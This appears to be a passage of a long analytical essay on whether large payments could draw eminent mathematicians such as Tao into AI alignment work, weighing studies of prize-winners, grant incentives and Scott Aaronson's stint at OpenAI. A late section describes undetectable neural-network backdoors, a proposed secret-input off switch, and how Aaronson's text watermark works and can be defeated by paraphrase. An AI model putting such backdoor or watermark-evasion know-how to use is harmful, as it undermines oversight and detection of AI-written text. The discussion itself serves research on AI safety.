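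By this stage the disagreement was less about native ability than about how decades of specialisation affect it, and there is some evidence on that question. Researchers used millions of papers and patents to measure how far each scientist or inventor had moved from their earlier work. They found a steep "pivot penalty", meaning that the further people moved, the less impact their new work had. The pattern held in nearly every field and has grown stronger over the past five decades. It also appeared when an outside shock pushed researchers out of an area or pulled them into a new one, which is roughly what a $5 million offer would do.

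That counts against the offer, but only to a limited extent. The data describe typical researchers, mostly moving between established fields, and those who moved a long way drew less on established combinations of earlier knowledge. That is less of a disadvantage in a pre-paradigmatic field, and Colbourn considers a fresh perspective the main benefit of bringing in outsiders.

### What a correlation would imply

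Some arithmetic shows how both users could be right. Suppose mathematical ability and alignment ability, measured in standard deviations above the average, are each normally distributed across the population. If their correlation is ρ, people who score x in mathematics have alignment scores that average ρx, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

If the correlation ρ between mathematical and alignment ability is 0.5, someone who is one in a million at mathematics, about 4.75 standard deviations above average, has an expected alignment score of 0.5 × 4.75, or about 2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.87. A score of 2.4 is roughly in the top 1% of the population, which is good but far from one in a million. If useful work takes a score above 4, which about one person in 30,000 has, the mathematician would have to beat their expected score by 1.9 standard deviations, and the chance of that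 is about 3%.

| Correlation | Expected alignment score | Where that ranks | Chance of a score above 4 | Compared with a random person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | top 17% | 0.09% | 30 times as likely |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | top 1% | 3% | 1,000 times as likely |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | top 0.007% | 37% | 12,000 times as likely |

If the correlation between mathematical ability and alignment ability is 0.5, Yudkowsky is right that a funder can't just hire a genius and expect great alignment work. Of every 100 hires, 97 would fall short, and about 70 million people would be at least as good at alignment as the typical hire. The people who want to make the offer are also right, because a mathematician of this rank is about a thousand times more likely to do great alignment work than a random person, whose chance is only 0.003%.

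Under the same assumptions, the offer would overlook nearly all of the best potential alignment researchers, because they are not great mathematicians. In a world of eight billion people, some 250,000 would score above 4 in alignment, and only around 300 of them would be among the 8,000 or so people who are at least one in a million at mathematics. Fields medallists are easier for a funder to find, though, because there is a list of them and no equivalent list of potential alignment researchers.

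Colbourn accepts most of this. He cites Michael Jordan, the best basketball player of his time, who couldn't become a top baseball player. But he argues that the person who looks best is still the best bet when the funder doesn't know which of the others is better. That's true only if the funder knows nothing about the candidates except their past achievements. A less celebrated person who has had one good idea about alignment may well be a better bet.

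The offer looks like a very poor use of money if the correlation is 0.2 and a very good one if it is 0.8. If useful work requires a score above 4, a correlation of about 0.4 gives the 1.2% chance of success needed to break even. The required score matters as much as the correlation. If it is 5, the chance at a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.12%, a tenth of what the offer needs. The example also treats ability as fixed and ignores the pivot penalty, so it overstates the chances of people late in their careers.

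### Choosing the candidates

If the best alignment researchers are people who bring order to confused subjects, Tao may not be the right medallist. The LessWrong user who preferred Scholze thought he was probably the greatest active mathematician, and said he had built his career on giving a settled framework to areas of mathematics that lacked one and was interested in using computers to check proofs. Another contributor took a similar view in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, and doubted that anyone could feasibly direct newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter. The contributor wrote that most people won't live with unresolved questions for years while continuing to examine the conceptual foundations, and named Scholze and Alexander Grothendieck, both Fields medallists, as examples of the right attitude.

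This argument is better than the appeal to general brilliance, but the objection about feedback still partly applies. Mathematicians can tell that a new framework is good because it helps them prove things they couldn't prove before, whereas alignment has no equally clear test. Another LessWrong user favoured Scott Aaronson because theoretical computer science seemed more relevant than Tao's fields. Choosing someone from a closer field would shorten the move into alignment, but it wouldn't change how anyone judges the results.

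#### A panel of alignment researchers

Colbourn thinks his dream-team panel solves half of Wentworth's problem, because experts, not the funder, would choose the people. The other half is giving those people the right incentives. Colbourn suspects this is best done without money, even though he proposes paying them millions of dollars.

The panel would know the literature and could spot common mistakes. But the panellists would have no record of success to show that their judgement was good, and they would disagree about the basics. The eight DeepMind researchers worked on the same team, yet they listed 16 of Yudkowsky's 43 points as the most controversial within the group, including whether alignment has a simple core. Panellists would probably choose people who suited their own approach. If the funder instead took only the names that most panellists agreed on, it would tend to get the famous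 ones, so it would again be picking people by their prizes. Choosing the panel would also take the same expertise the funder was trying to do without.

#### A trial retreat

A retreat has the advantage of testing candidates on alignment itself. The first user in the November 2021 exchange thought alignment researchers could judge a newcomer's early ideas even if the newcomer was far cleverer, just as English professors could tell whether Tao had a talent for writing.

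If that comparison is fair, even a crude trial would help a great deal. Suppose the guests are all one in a million at mathematics, mathematical and alignment ability have a correlation of 0.5, and the judges' errors are as large as the spread of alignment ability in the whole population. Among the tenth of guests with the best marks, the chance of an alignment score above 4 would then be about 18%, compared with 3% for the whole group. The judges would also turn away about 40% of the guests who score above 4. If the judges can't recognise promise at all, the chance stays at 3%.

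Alignment researchers have nothing comparable to the centuries of agreed examples of good writing that English professors can learn from. Two weeks is also a short time to judge whether someone is willing to spend years on a question. Interest would be easier to detect at the retreat, because boredom is easy to spot, and genuine interest was one of the conditions in Yudkowsky's concession.

#### Younger or less famous mathematicians

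Late in the 2021 exchange, the first user said that people past a certain age change their beliefs much less readily than the young. The user had not known how old Tao was and said his age would strongly affect how good the proposal looked. Tao was 46 then and is 51 now. Scholze is 12 years younger. Colbourn suggests that older prizewinners' technical knowledge could more than make up for any difficulty in adapting. He asks how often winners of big prizes go on to do further revolutionary work, but has no data. One of his alternatives is to approach the graduate students of top prizewinners, particularly prizewinners who take on very few.

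Under the same assumptions, hiring several less famous mathematicians looks better than hiring one star. A mathematician 4 standard deviations above average in mathematics, or about one in 30,000, has a 1% chance of being more than 4 standard deviations above average in alignment when the correlation is 0.5. That is a third of the chance for someone who is one in a million. But for the price of one fellow, a funder could hire 20 of the less famous mathematicians at junior salaries, with a 19% chance that at least one of them would score that high in alignment. The group also does better than the star at correlations of 0.2 and 0.8, so a funder would need some other reason to prefer the star, such as publicity or the shortage of supervisors.

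By 2022, one LessWrong user who had supported hiring geniuses had come to think it was a mistake to assume that only geniuses are useful in a pre-paradigmatic field. The user now favoured funding a large number of PhD students, promising 80% of them research posts of three to five years afterwards, and then giving 80% of those people tenure. Nearly two-thirds of the students would end up with permanent jobs. Secure posts would let people work on slow problems without having to produce quick results, but the funder would have to pay hundreds of salaries for decades and still couldn't tell which of those people were doing good work.

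## Whether money moves eminent scientists

In the November 2021 LessWrong exchange about paying Tao $10 million, Yudkowsky reported that whenever he asked about trying something like this, his advisers all said that nobody can pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that he and his colleagues had already verified extensively that it doesn't work particularly well on university professors. He didn't name the advisers or describe the attempts. One reader couldn't tell whether Tao had said no or whether people assumed he wasn't interested because he had never got in touch. The reader thought Tao's silence would mean little, since few people had heard of MIRI.

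The advisers could have meant that such people don't want more money, that they don't want to work on alignment, or that they would do the work badly if they took it for the money. A mathematician who accepted the offer but worked half-heartedly would cost a funder far more than one who refused.

The advisers' claim also leaves open whether a large offer could make an uninteresting problem interesting. David Manheim put the idea to someone at MIRI, who thought the money might alert mathematicians that there could be interesting questions but probably wouldn't get them to change focus by itself. This person said part of the problem was that AI safety had no good, well-defined mathematical questions for them to work on.

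### What medallists do after the medal

The best data on the people Colbourn most wanted to invite come from *Prizes and Productivity*, in which the economists Borjas and Doran (2013) studied how winning the Fields Medal changes a mathematician's later work. They needed to compare the winners with people who could easily have won, and the prize's rules exclude many of them. Oded Schramm, for example, missed the age limit for the 2002 medal by three weeks. A younger mathematician who had worked with him on follow-up research won in 2006.

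Borjas and Doran compared 47 Fields medallists with 43 contenders who had won one of six other leading prizes but not the medal. They started with 92 such contenders, dropped six whose birth dates they couldn't confirm, and kept the half of the rest whose early work had attracted the most citations per year. Both groups published three or four papers a year until the medallists won or the contenders became too old to win. After that, the medallists published fewer papers than the contenders.

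| Outcome | Change for medallists after the medal, relative to contenders |
| --- | --- |
| Papers per year | down 1.4, or about 24% |
| Chance of publishing anything in a given year | down 12 percentage points |
| Chance that a year's papers rank in the top 0.5% for citations | down 16 points |
| New doctoral students per year | down 0.1 |
| Chance that a paper is far from the author's original fields | up 16 to 21 points |

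For the last of these measures, Borjas and Doran used the American Mathematical Society's list of 73 mathematical fields. They took the two fields in which each person had published most before the medal, added the 15 fields most closely related to each, and counted papers in any other field as far away. Before the medal, about 5% of each group's papers were far away. Afterwards the share rose to 10% for contenders and 25% for medallists, who often went outside pure mathematics.

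Medallists are more willing than equally good colleagues to try unfamiliar topics, which is encouraging for the offer. But cash had little to do with it, because the medal pays only $15,000. The medal brought prestige and a wider choice of jobs, which made it safer to try something new. Medallists also chose the new topics themselves. They publish two or three papers a year, and a quarter of those are on new topics, so they write less than one such paper a year, which is much less than a year of full-time work on someone else's problem.

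A paper in an unfamiliar field took its author roughly ten weeks longer than usual, a surprisingly short delay that a one-year fellowship could cover. Moving into alignment would probably take longer, because this figure covers only moves that led to a published paper, on subjects the authors had chosen.

Borjas and Doran roughly estimate that these moves explain about half of the fall in output. Economists would expect leisure to explain some of the rest, since people tend to work less when they become better off, but the study doesn't measure leisure directly. A $5 million offer would enrich a fellow far more than the medal's prize money does, so a funder should expect some fellows to work less.

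The most favourable evidence for the offer is what a few medallists achieved after moving to other subjects. Borjas and Doran name three who brought mathematics to a distant applied subject: René Thom with catastrophe theory, David Mumford with the mathematics of vision, and Stephen Smale with chaos theory. Smale astonished a young physicist by saying he was working on oscillators, such as pendulums and springs, which physicists consider elementary, but his reputation protected him from looking foolish.

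Three out of 47 is about 6%, well above the 1.2% chance of useful work that the worked example needed to break even. None of the contenders did anything comparable. But all three medallists followed their own curiosity, and no funder had to predict where it would lead.

### The price of a change of topic

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied a situation closer to the offer, in which a funder picks the topic and puts up money for it, though the scientists were biomedical researchers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly pays for ideas that scientists propose themselves, but it sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for work on a narrow subject, such as treating opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), he used scientists' responses to these calls to estimate what it takes to change the direction of their research.

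Myers compared each funding call with a scientist's earlier publications, then checked whether the scientist applied. Someone who applies for money to work on an unfamiliar subject presumably thinks it worth the trouble of switching. Myers could estimate how much extra funding makes up for a given change of topic by analyzing enough of these decisions and adjusting for how many rivals each applicant expected.

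Myers estimates that NIH applicants would need four times as much expected funding to choose a project one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work, measured across the new projects that applicants proposed. This is a tiny change, as an example from Myers's online appendix shows. For a researcher who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be an unusually similar next project, and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The researcher would need four times as much expected funding to choose the HIV-like virus over dengue.

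The fourfold increase came to an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier draft in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. Colbourn's $5 million is about 15 times that, so if each further standard deviation also requires four times as much money, it would move a researcher about two standard deviations. In the vaccine example, that is the distance between testing the dengue vaccine and finding a new way of monitoring mutations in the HIV-like virus. A move from number theory to AI alignment is surely much larger.

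This extrapolation goes well beyond Myers's data, and the comparison understates the offer's appeal for two reasons. Scientists can't spend a research grant on a house or give it to charity, so $5 million in personal pay should be more persuasive than $5 million in grants. Biomedical researchers who change topic may also need new equipment, which often costs more than $100,000 per item, whereas mathematicians would need almost none. Mathematicians would still have to make the mental switch, which is what the advisers were talking about.

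The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of Myers's results, reports that a topic's similarity to scientists' past work affected whether they applied far more than the money available did. Being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. A funder following this evidence would look for mathematicians whose work is already close to alignment before considering a higher fee.

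Money did change what scientists worked on once they accepted it. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years. A fellowship's influence might fade too, so the common hope that a mathematician would stay in alignment after a year's pay needs some other basis, such as interest in the work.

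Myers also estimated that the targeted grants may have attracted more productive scientists, and that this gain may have outweighed the extra cost of steering them. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that targeted money attracts weaker candidates. However, the NIH awards these grants through expert review of detailed proposals in established sciences. An AI-risk funder would have no comparable way to screen out weak candidates.

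### Whether paid work is worse work

Psychologists have evidence that pay can reduce people's interest in a task. In experiments around 1970, Edward Deci gave students an absorbing puzzle and paid some of them a dollar for each solution. He compared how much free time students spent on the puzzle before the payments began and after they stopped. That time fell among the paid students relative to those who were never paid. Later experiments found similar effects, though researchers have argued for decades about how general they are.

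It's hard to say what this implies for a Fields medallist, because the students already liked the puzzle and so had some interest to lose, while the offer targets people who haven't yet taken up alignment. The danger is greater for a mathematician who was beginning to find the subject interesting and might have worked on it unpaid, since a contract could make the work feel like an obligation. Colbourn's retreat would reduce the risk a little, because guests could find out whether they liked the problem before anyone mentioned a fee.

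People also give up pay to keep control of their research. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, a 2004 study by the economist Scott Stern, compared the job offers that each biologist had received from different employers. Firms that let researchers pursue and publish their own work tended to offer lower wages. This fits the advisers' view that scientists care about choosing their problems. But a large enough sum might still persuade them to give up some of that freedom. The biologists were choosing between ordinary salaries early in their careers, so the study doesn't show how much money would persuade a tenured professor.

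The advisers' claim therefore looks too strong for scientists in general, because extra money persuades some of them to change topic and they produce real work afterwards. It is much more plausible for long moves by people who already have secure jobs and can work on whatever they like.

### Mathematicians who took the money, and some who didn't

In June 2022 a LessWrong user with a background in mathematics answered Yudkowsky with examples. One was Abhinav Kumar, who had left an associate professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund that uses mathematical models to trade. Kumar was one of the five mathematicians who found the densest way to pack equal spheres in 24 dimensions, as was Maryna Viazovska, who won a Fields Medal in July 2022. The user conceded that outsiders could not tell whether money was the reason for any particular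 move, but thought it must be part of the reason for a substantial fraction of them.

Hedge funds pay far more than universities, and they hire excellent mathematicians. But someone who joins Renaissance also gets a long-term career, strong colleagues and a problem with frequent feedback from the market. Kumar may have liked the work. The example refutes the idea that talented mathematicians are indifferent to money, but it can't show that money would get them to work on something they found dull.

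James Simons, the mathematician who founded Renaissance, once took a job similar to the proposed fellowship. According to the New York Times (2014), a government contractor in Princeton recruited him from academia in 1964 to break codes for the National Security Agency. The job paid well and left him time for his own mathematics. Simons was a poor programmer, but he made real progress on the codes. So an employer can choose the problem and still get good work from a first-rate mathematician, at least when the problem is mathematical and the solver can tell when it is solved. However, Simons was only 26 when he was recruited, while the proposals are for mathematicians who are already world-leading.

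In the 2021 exchange, a supporter of the offer cited John von Neumann, who occasionally did contract work for very large sums. Von Neumann was also strongly interested in computing and weapons, so the fees alone explain little about why he took the work.

Tao has turned down the kind of job that Kumar took. According to *Why this maths genius refuses to work for a hedge fund* (Bennett, 2022), he had received offers from the finance sector over the years but preferred to choose his own problems. He said a hedge fund would ask him to solve a very specific problem to make it money, which didn't appeal to him. He had a comfortable life and everything he needed from his job, and he felt that his work could help people.

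This partly answers Colbourn, who had asked how many such people had ever refused a very large sum. Nobody has published the size of the offers to Tao, so they may have been much smaller than the ones Colbourn had in mind. Some of Tao's reasons also apply less to alignment. A fellowship that let him explore the subject freely would be less confining than a trading desk, and it would aim to protect people rather than make a profit. But if he already has everything he needs and believes his work is useful, a funder would have to persuade him that alignment is more useful, and a higher fee wouldn't do that.

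#### Huawei's medallists

The same LessWrong user pointed out that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had recruited four Fields medallists by mid-2022. One was Laurent Lafforgue, who won the medal in 2002 and left a leading research institute near Paris to join the company. On its face, this is the strongest evidence against the advisers, because a wealthy organisation sought out mathematicians of this rank and hired several.

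However, the medallists reportedly kept to their own subjects. Lafforgue had already turned to topos theory, a very abstract area that connects geometry and logic, and he continued with it at Huawei. The company gained their prestige and advice, and perhaps some useful mathematics in the long run. An AI-risk funder could probably hire a medallist on the same terms, but it might pay $5 million for a year of work on topos theory rather than alignment.

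#### Perelman's refusals

The Russian Grigori Perelman is the most famous example of a mathematician whom money couldn't persuade. He proved the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about three-dimensional shapes, then refused the Fields Medal in 2006 and a $1 million Millennium Prize in 2010. He said he turned down the million dollars because he found the mathematical community's decisions unjust. He thought Richard Hamilton, an American mathematician whose methods he had built on, deserved as much credit as he did.

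Perelman objected to how other people were handing out credit, which doesn't mean he had no use for money. Both rewards were also for work he had finished, so his refusals don't show whether he would have taken on a new problem for pay. He is also very unusual, since he is the only one of the 52 mathematicians awarded the Fields Medal by 2013 who refused it.

#### The Breakthrough Prize

The first five winners of the $3 million Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics all took the money. One of them, Terence Tao, had tried to talk Yuri Milner out of the award, partly because "I don't feel like I've done enough yet", according to Scientific American's *With Awards Like the Breakthrough Prize, Who Needs a Nobel?* Another winner, Jacob Lurie, looked Milner up before answering his email and assumed that Milner wanted advice on whom to choose.

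Accepting a prize commits the winner to nothing, so the five acceptances are weak evidence of whether these mathematicians would change topic for money. Having won also makes them slightly more likely to refuse the fellowship. A winner who already has $3 million has less use for another $5 million, and one who felt undeserving of a prize for years of finished work may feel worse about taking a larger sum to work in a field where he has done nothing. Lurie's reaction supports Colbourn's view about who should make the approach, because it shows that a well-known billionaire can get a meeting with a leading mathematician by sending a short email.

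### Students, institutes and time

Colbourn replies that people who say money doesn't motivate them may be thinking only of what they could buy for themselves. A mathematician with no interest in luxury might still want to pay for students, a research institute or years without teaching. One commenter on his proposal was unconvinced, and said that top mathematicians who thought about money as effective altruists do would mostly not be publishing papers in pure mathematics.

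The Breakthrough winners provide some evidence for Colbourn, since they had no trouble thinking of good uses for money. Tao considered spending part of his prize on online mathematical collaboration, according to the Daily Bruin (2014), UCLA's student newspaper. The five winners also each gave $100,000 to fellowships for graduate students in developing countries. Richard Taylor, another winner, said they had considered "many very exciting mathematical projects" before choosing the fellowships, according to Breakthrough Prize's *Math Fellowship for Developing Countries Launched by Laureates, International Mathematical Union*. But each gave only about 3% of the prize to the fellowships, and the projects were all for mathematics. Someone who wants money to help mathematics may be unwilling to leave mathematics for a year to get it.

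Access to students seems a weak inducement for medallists, who can attract as many as they want. Borjas and Doran found that medallists took on slightly fewer students after winning, though the difference was barely statistically significant. They also note that mathematicians don't usually need expensive facilities to prove theorems, which limits what a research budget can do for them.

The evidence on how much scientists value time is mixed. Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham surveyed professors across many fields about the size and length of grants. Nature reported in 2024 that the professors valued a 1% increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in duration, and were very unwilling to accept less money for a longer grant. Most of them presumably had laboratories or staff to pay for, and all could hope for another grant when the current one ended. A mathematician who mainly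 needs time to think might answer differently. Medallists used some of their new freedom to explore, which suggests that they value open-ended time. A fellowship with an assigned subject would give them less of it than an ordinary sabbatical.

Funding an institute may be the best inducement, especially when public funding is insecure. In the summer of 2025 the US government suspended hundreds of research grants at UCLA, including Tao's own and the main grant of the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, where he helps to run programmes. A court soon ordered the government to restore the money, but the institute had to turn to private donors in the meantime. The grant was worth roughly $5 million a year, the same as Colbourn's basic fee. Tao had said three years earlier that he had everything he needed from his job, but by then he plainly needed money for the institute, and a funder could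 have offered enough to matter.

A funder could have made that donation in return for a year of Tao's time, or given the money without conditions and asked him to attend a retreat. The exchange would have been a clearer test of the advisers' claim, but it would also have looked like taking advantage of an emergency. The gift would not have paid directly for alignment research, but it might have led Tao to consider the problem seriously, which would be enough if the problem is as interesting as its supporters believe.

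## What happened when eminent researchers were asked before 2026

No AI-risk funder seems to have tried such an exchange with Tao or anyone else of his rank. But people did approach, or plan to approach, a few eminent researchers about alignment in other ways. The best-documented case is Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who blogged about his own recruitment. Most of the other reports are second-hand.

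| Who was approached | By whom | Money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terence Tao | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, in conversation | None mentioned | No public sign that Tao took it up |
| Terence Tao | Unnamed person, planned for mid-2022 | Unknown | Never reported |
| Maxim Kontsevich, Fields medallist | An acquaintance who was considering it | Unknown | Never reported |
| Scott Aaronson | Jan Leike of OpenAI, 2022 | Not stated | Accepted, and stayed two years |
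| Edward Kmett, programmer | MIRI | Reportedly $400,000 a year | Reportedly worked there for years |
| University professors | MIRI, before November 2021 | Unknown | Reportedly poor |

### Tao and Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, described his conversation with Tao to Hannah Fry, who presents *DeepMind: The Podcast*. Hassabis imagined that as developers got close to AGI, they might pause making their systems more powerful so that researchers could analyse them in detail and perhaps prove their limits mathematically. He thought all the world's greatest minds should be working on the problem by then, and had told Tao that it was more pressing than even the best problem in mathematics. He called the plan "Avengers assembled", after the superhero team.

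This falls well short of an offer. Hassabis mentioned no salary or contract, and by his own account he didn't quite tell Tao the full plan. The plan was also for a time when AGI was near, which Hassabis then thought might be a decade or two away, so Tao could have agreed to it and continued his work in mathematics.

An archive page called *Terence Tao* preserves a summary from the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which Hassabis had asked Tao about working on alignment, with "no sign Tao is interested". The summary makes the conversation sound more like a job enquiry than Hassabis did, and the comment about Tao's interest is an outsider's guess based on Tao's silence.

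Tao seems never to have said publicly whether he would work on alignment, paid or unpaid. His best-known remarks on AI are about mathematics. *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (Simons Foundation, 2026) reports that at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, he discussed AI's future in mathematics and why mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about their goals and values. One LessWrong participant found his public views on AI very conservative and mostly concerned with what it can already do. Someone with those views may not see alignment as urgent, but that is a guess.

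### The email that nobody sent

The email P. drafted in June 2022 would not have tested the offer either, because it named no sum. P. relied on other people's authority, writing that Hassabis and Yudkowsky both wanted Tao and that the problem was urgent and would affect his family. One critic replied that Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's judgement of what was important. They suggested sending him the technical arguments that alignment researchers make to each other instead of the introductory course P. had linked to. A user with a background in mathematics pointed out that cranks already fill the comments on Tao's blog, some telling him he is spending his time badly, and that he ignores them.

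Some of the other suggestions were better than the email. One was to ask academics who already took AI risk seriously, such as the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, to write to their colleagues. Another was to pay Tao $50,000 to discuss the subject. That is 1% of Colbourn's basic fee, and it would have shown whether money could get Tao's attention before anyone tried to buy a year of his time. Nobody in the discussion reported trying it.

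A third suggestion was that the government should ask. Tao had joined President Biden's council of science advisers, and the user with the mathematics background took this as a sign that Tao would work on policy problems outside his own research. P. refused to contact anyone in politics, and thought it would be a nightmare if politicians took an interest in AGI.

After hearing that someone else would approach Tao, P. turned to other targets, including Hassabis and Kontsevich. In a second draft email, P. urged Hassabis to assemble his team at once, arguing that the theoretical work had to start early because competitors would keep going if DeepMind paused near the end. Kontsevich had said on a 2014 panel with Tao that AI might match human mathematicians within his lifetime, and that working on it might be immoral. An acquaintance of his was considering contacting him. When a reader later asked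 for updates, nobody reported any. The approaches to Tao and Kontsevich may have failed, gone well in private or never happened, so they shouldn't count as refusals.

The user with the mathematics background thought Aaronson was a better prospect than Tao, because Aaronson already knew the arguments and had said what would persuade him to work on alignment. The user proposed that effective altruists formally offer him $500,000, but OpenAI had recruited him by then.

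### How OpenAI recruited Aaronson

Aaronson, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who works mainly on quantum computing, had known about the AI-risk movement since about 2005 and kept his distance. He could accept that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but he didn't see what anyone could do about it. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from November 2022, he explained that alignment had seemed to him to lack both experiments and a rigorous mathematical theory, and that he believed a science needs at least one of them so that researchers can tell when they have taken a wrong turn.

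In February 2022 Aaronson praised DeepMind's AlphaCode, which could solve problems from programming contests, in the blog post *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*. A reader, Max Ra, asked what would persuade him to work on alignment for a week, a month or a semester. Aaronson replied that he would need a technical question that somebody might be able to answer. It could be small, but it had to interest him, and he had to feel he had an unusual angle on it. He said he had a terrible record of working on things out of obligation, and that his whole career had consisted of getting nerd-sniped by one puzzle after another.

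Another reader, Matt Putz, asked whether any sum would make Aaronson spend a year on the problem. Aaronson answered that for him it wasn't about money. He thought $500,000 might be enough to justify a year's leave to his family, provided that some team had interesting problems he could contribute to. He added that the team could probably better spend the money on other people, perhaps his own students. People on LessWrong were soon treating $500,000 as the price of a year of his work, although he had said only that it might be enough if he had a good problem to work on.

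A third reader made up some problems that might appeal to Aaronson, such as measuring the gap in computational complexity between aligned and unaligned AI. Aaronson agreed that this was exactly the sort of problem that would make him feel interested, rather than just feel that he ought to be.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask Aaronson whether he was serious. OpenAI's pitch drew on interactive proofs, a topic in Aaronson's field of complexity theory. Computer scientists have proved that a weak checker can verify the claims of a far more powerful but untrustworthy prover by asking it a series of questions. A person checking the work of a superhuman AI would be in a similar position. When Aaronson visited safety researchers that June, he found them even keener on complexity theory than he was. Much of that enthusiasm came from Paul Christiano, a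 former student of Aaronson's at MIT.

Aaronson announced the job in *OpenAI!*, a June 2022 blog post. He took a year's leave, worked mostly from home in Texas, and kept 30% of his time for his quantum research centre, his students and his postdocs. He didn't state his pay, so the $500,000 is not evidence of what OpenAI paid him. He said he had changed his mind mainly because Christiano and others had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory, and because models such as GPT-3 had made it possible to test ideas about alignment. He also admitted that he had waited until the subject was respectable.

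The arrangement was much like Colbourn's fellowship, but an AI company paid for it, and Aaronson joined because the work interested him. This fits what Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky's advisers had said about motivation. A funder could have done what Leike did, which was to notice that Aaronson had said publicly what would interest him and message him about it.

### What he produced

Aaronson looked for projects that OpenAI could use in current models, that addressed a real safety worry, and that theoretical computer science could contribute to. He had feared that no project would meet all three conditions. His main project in the first five months was a statistical watermark, a hidden signal that would let OpenAI prove that its model had written a given text.

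A language model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model gives a probability to each of about 100,000 possible tokens, and OpenAI's server normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. With Aaronson's watermark, the choice only looks random. The server uses a secret key to turn each candidate token, together with the few tokens before it, into a number between 0 and 1. If several tokens are equally likely, it picks the one with the highest number. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, so readers notice nothing odd about the text. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by recomputing the numbers for a finished text and checking whether they are suspiciously high.

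When the tokens aren't equally likely, always taking the highest number would make rare tokens far too common. One rule avoids this by raising each token's number r to the power 1/p, where p is the token's probability, and choosing the token with the largest result. A token with a 10% probability then comes up exactly 10% of the time, as it would without the watermark.

Suppose every step is a choice between two equally likely tokens. In ordinary text, the numbers average 0.5. In watermarked text, each is the larger of two random numbers, so they average about 0.67. Over 100 tokens, an average that high would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million texts. In real text, many tokens are almost determined by the context, and these carry hardly any signal. If only half the tokens involved a real choice, the same confidence would require about four times as much text. Hendrik Kirchner,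 an OpenAI engineer, built a working prototype that needed a few hundred tokens.

The watermark survives small edits because most of the short runs of tokens stay intact when someone deletes a few words or moves a sentence. But anyone can defeat it by having another AI paraphrase the text. Aaronson hoped the watermark would make plagiarism, mass propaganda and impersonation harder.

This was good work, done quickly by someone new to the field. But it was hardly alignment research, because a watermark doesn't help make a model pursue what its developers intend. It seems unlikely to reduce the probability of catastrophe by anywhere near the half point that the worked example requires.

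His other projects were closer to alignment but much less developed. Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two other computer scientists had shown how to hide a backdoor in a simple neural network so well that even someone who could see every parameter couldn't feasibly find it. Some people saw this as bad news for efforts to make AI safe by looking inside it. Aaronson proposed using such a backdoor as an off switch. Developers would train a powerful AI to shut down when it received a secret input, and the AI would have no practical way to remove the switch without rebuilding itself from scratch. Nobody had tested this when he described it, and the proof that the backdoor was undetectable covered only shallow networks.

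He was also working on a theory of learning in situations where a wrong guess is fatal, using the computer game Minesweeper as his model. He didn't know whether the theory would help with AI safety.

Meanwhile, in weekly calls with Aaronson, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, encouraged the concrete projects but said he really wanted the mathematical definition of goodness, or of an AI loving humanity. Aaronson promised to keep thinking about it, but found it hard to make progress on anything so large. His experience supports the worry that a brilliant theorist who can't find a way to approach the central problem will turn to related problems where it's possible to prove theorems. Working on those may still be the best use of the theorist's time, but it isn't what Colbourn hoped to pay for.

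### Aaronson's verdict

In the lecture, Aaronson placed himself in a "reform" branch of alignment rather than adopting the views of the people who had first tried to interest him. This branch covers both the everyday harms of current systems and more speculative dangers, and it aims for progress that the wider scientific community can recognise. He was still working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety when he discussed these views in April 2023 on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk research.

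Aaronson stayed at OpenAI for two years instead of the planned one. In May 2024, he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company still hadn't deployed the watermark, and that he planned to spend his remaining months trying to get it closer to release. Leike and Sutskever, who had recruited him, had both resigned, and OpenAI was splitting up their team. A funder that hired a mathematician could run into the same difficulty, because even finished work may depend on an AI company to put it into practice.

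Aaronson didn't regret the move. He called his 15 years of mostly avoiding the subject a huge mistake. He planned to shift some of his academic work towards problems that connect theoretical computer science with AI safety, recruit students who wanted to work on them, and apply for grants. He was open to more sabbaticals at AI organisations but expected to remain mainly an academic.

These plans are the best evidence for the common hope that a great theorist who spent a year on alignment would want to keep working on it. Aaronson's interest may last longer than the effect of the targeted grants that Myers studied, because it began before he was paid. But plans made in the last months of a job are weak evidence of what someone will be doing five years later.

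He also warned, in reply to a reader, that requests to formalise some idea are "a dime a dozen", while good, precisely stated conjectures are much rarer. He had found a few, including a type of problem that comes up both in interpreting AI models and in quantum computing. Finding that one took a specialist with an unusual combination of interests, so a funder might have to pay for a lot of searching before it got any theorems.

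### MIRI's hiring and the missing failures

MIRI should know more than anyone about paying talented outsiders to work on alignment, but it has published little about how that went. Yudkowsky's remark about university professors is first-hand, but he didn't say how much MIRI offered them, or whether they turned the money down or took it and did poor work. A funder could learn almost nothing about an offer of $5 million from a failed offer of an ordinary research grant.

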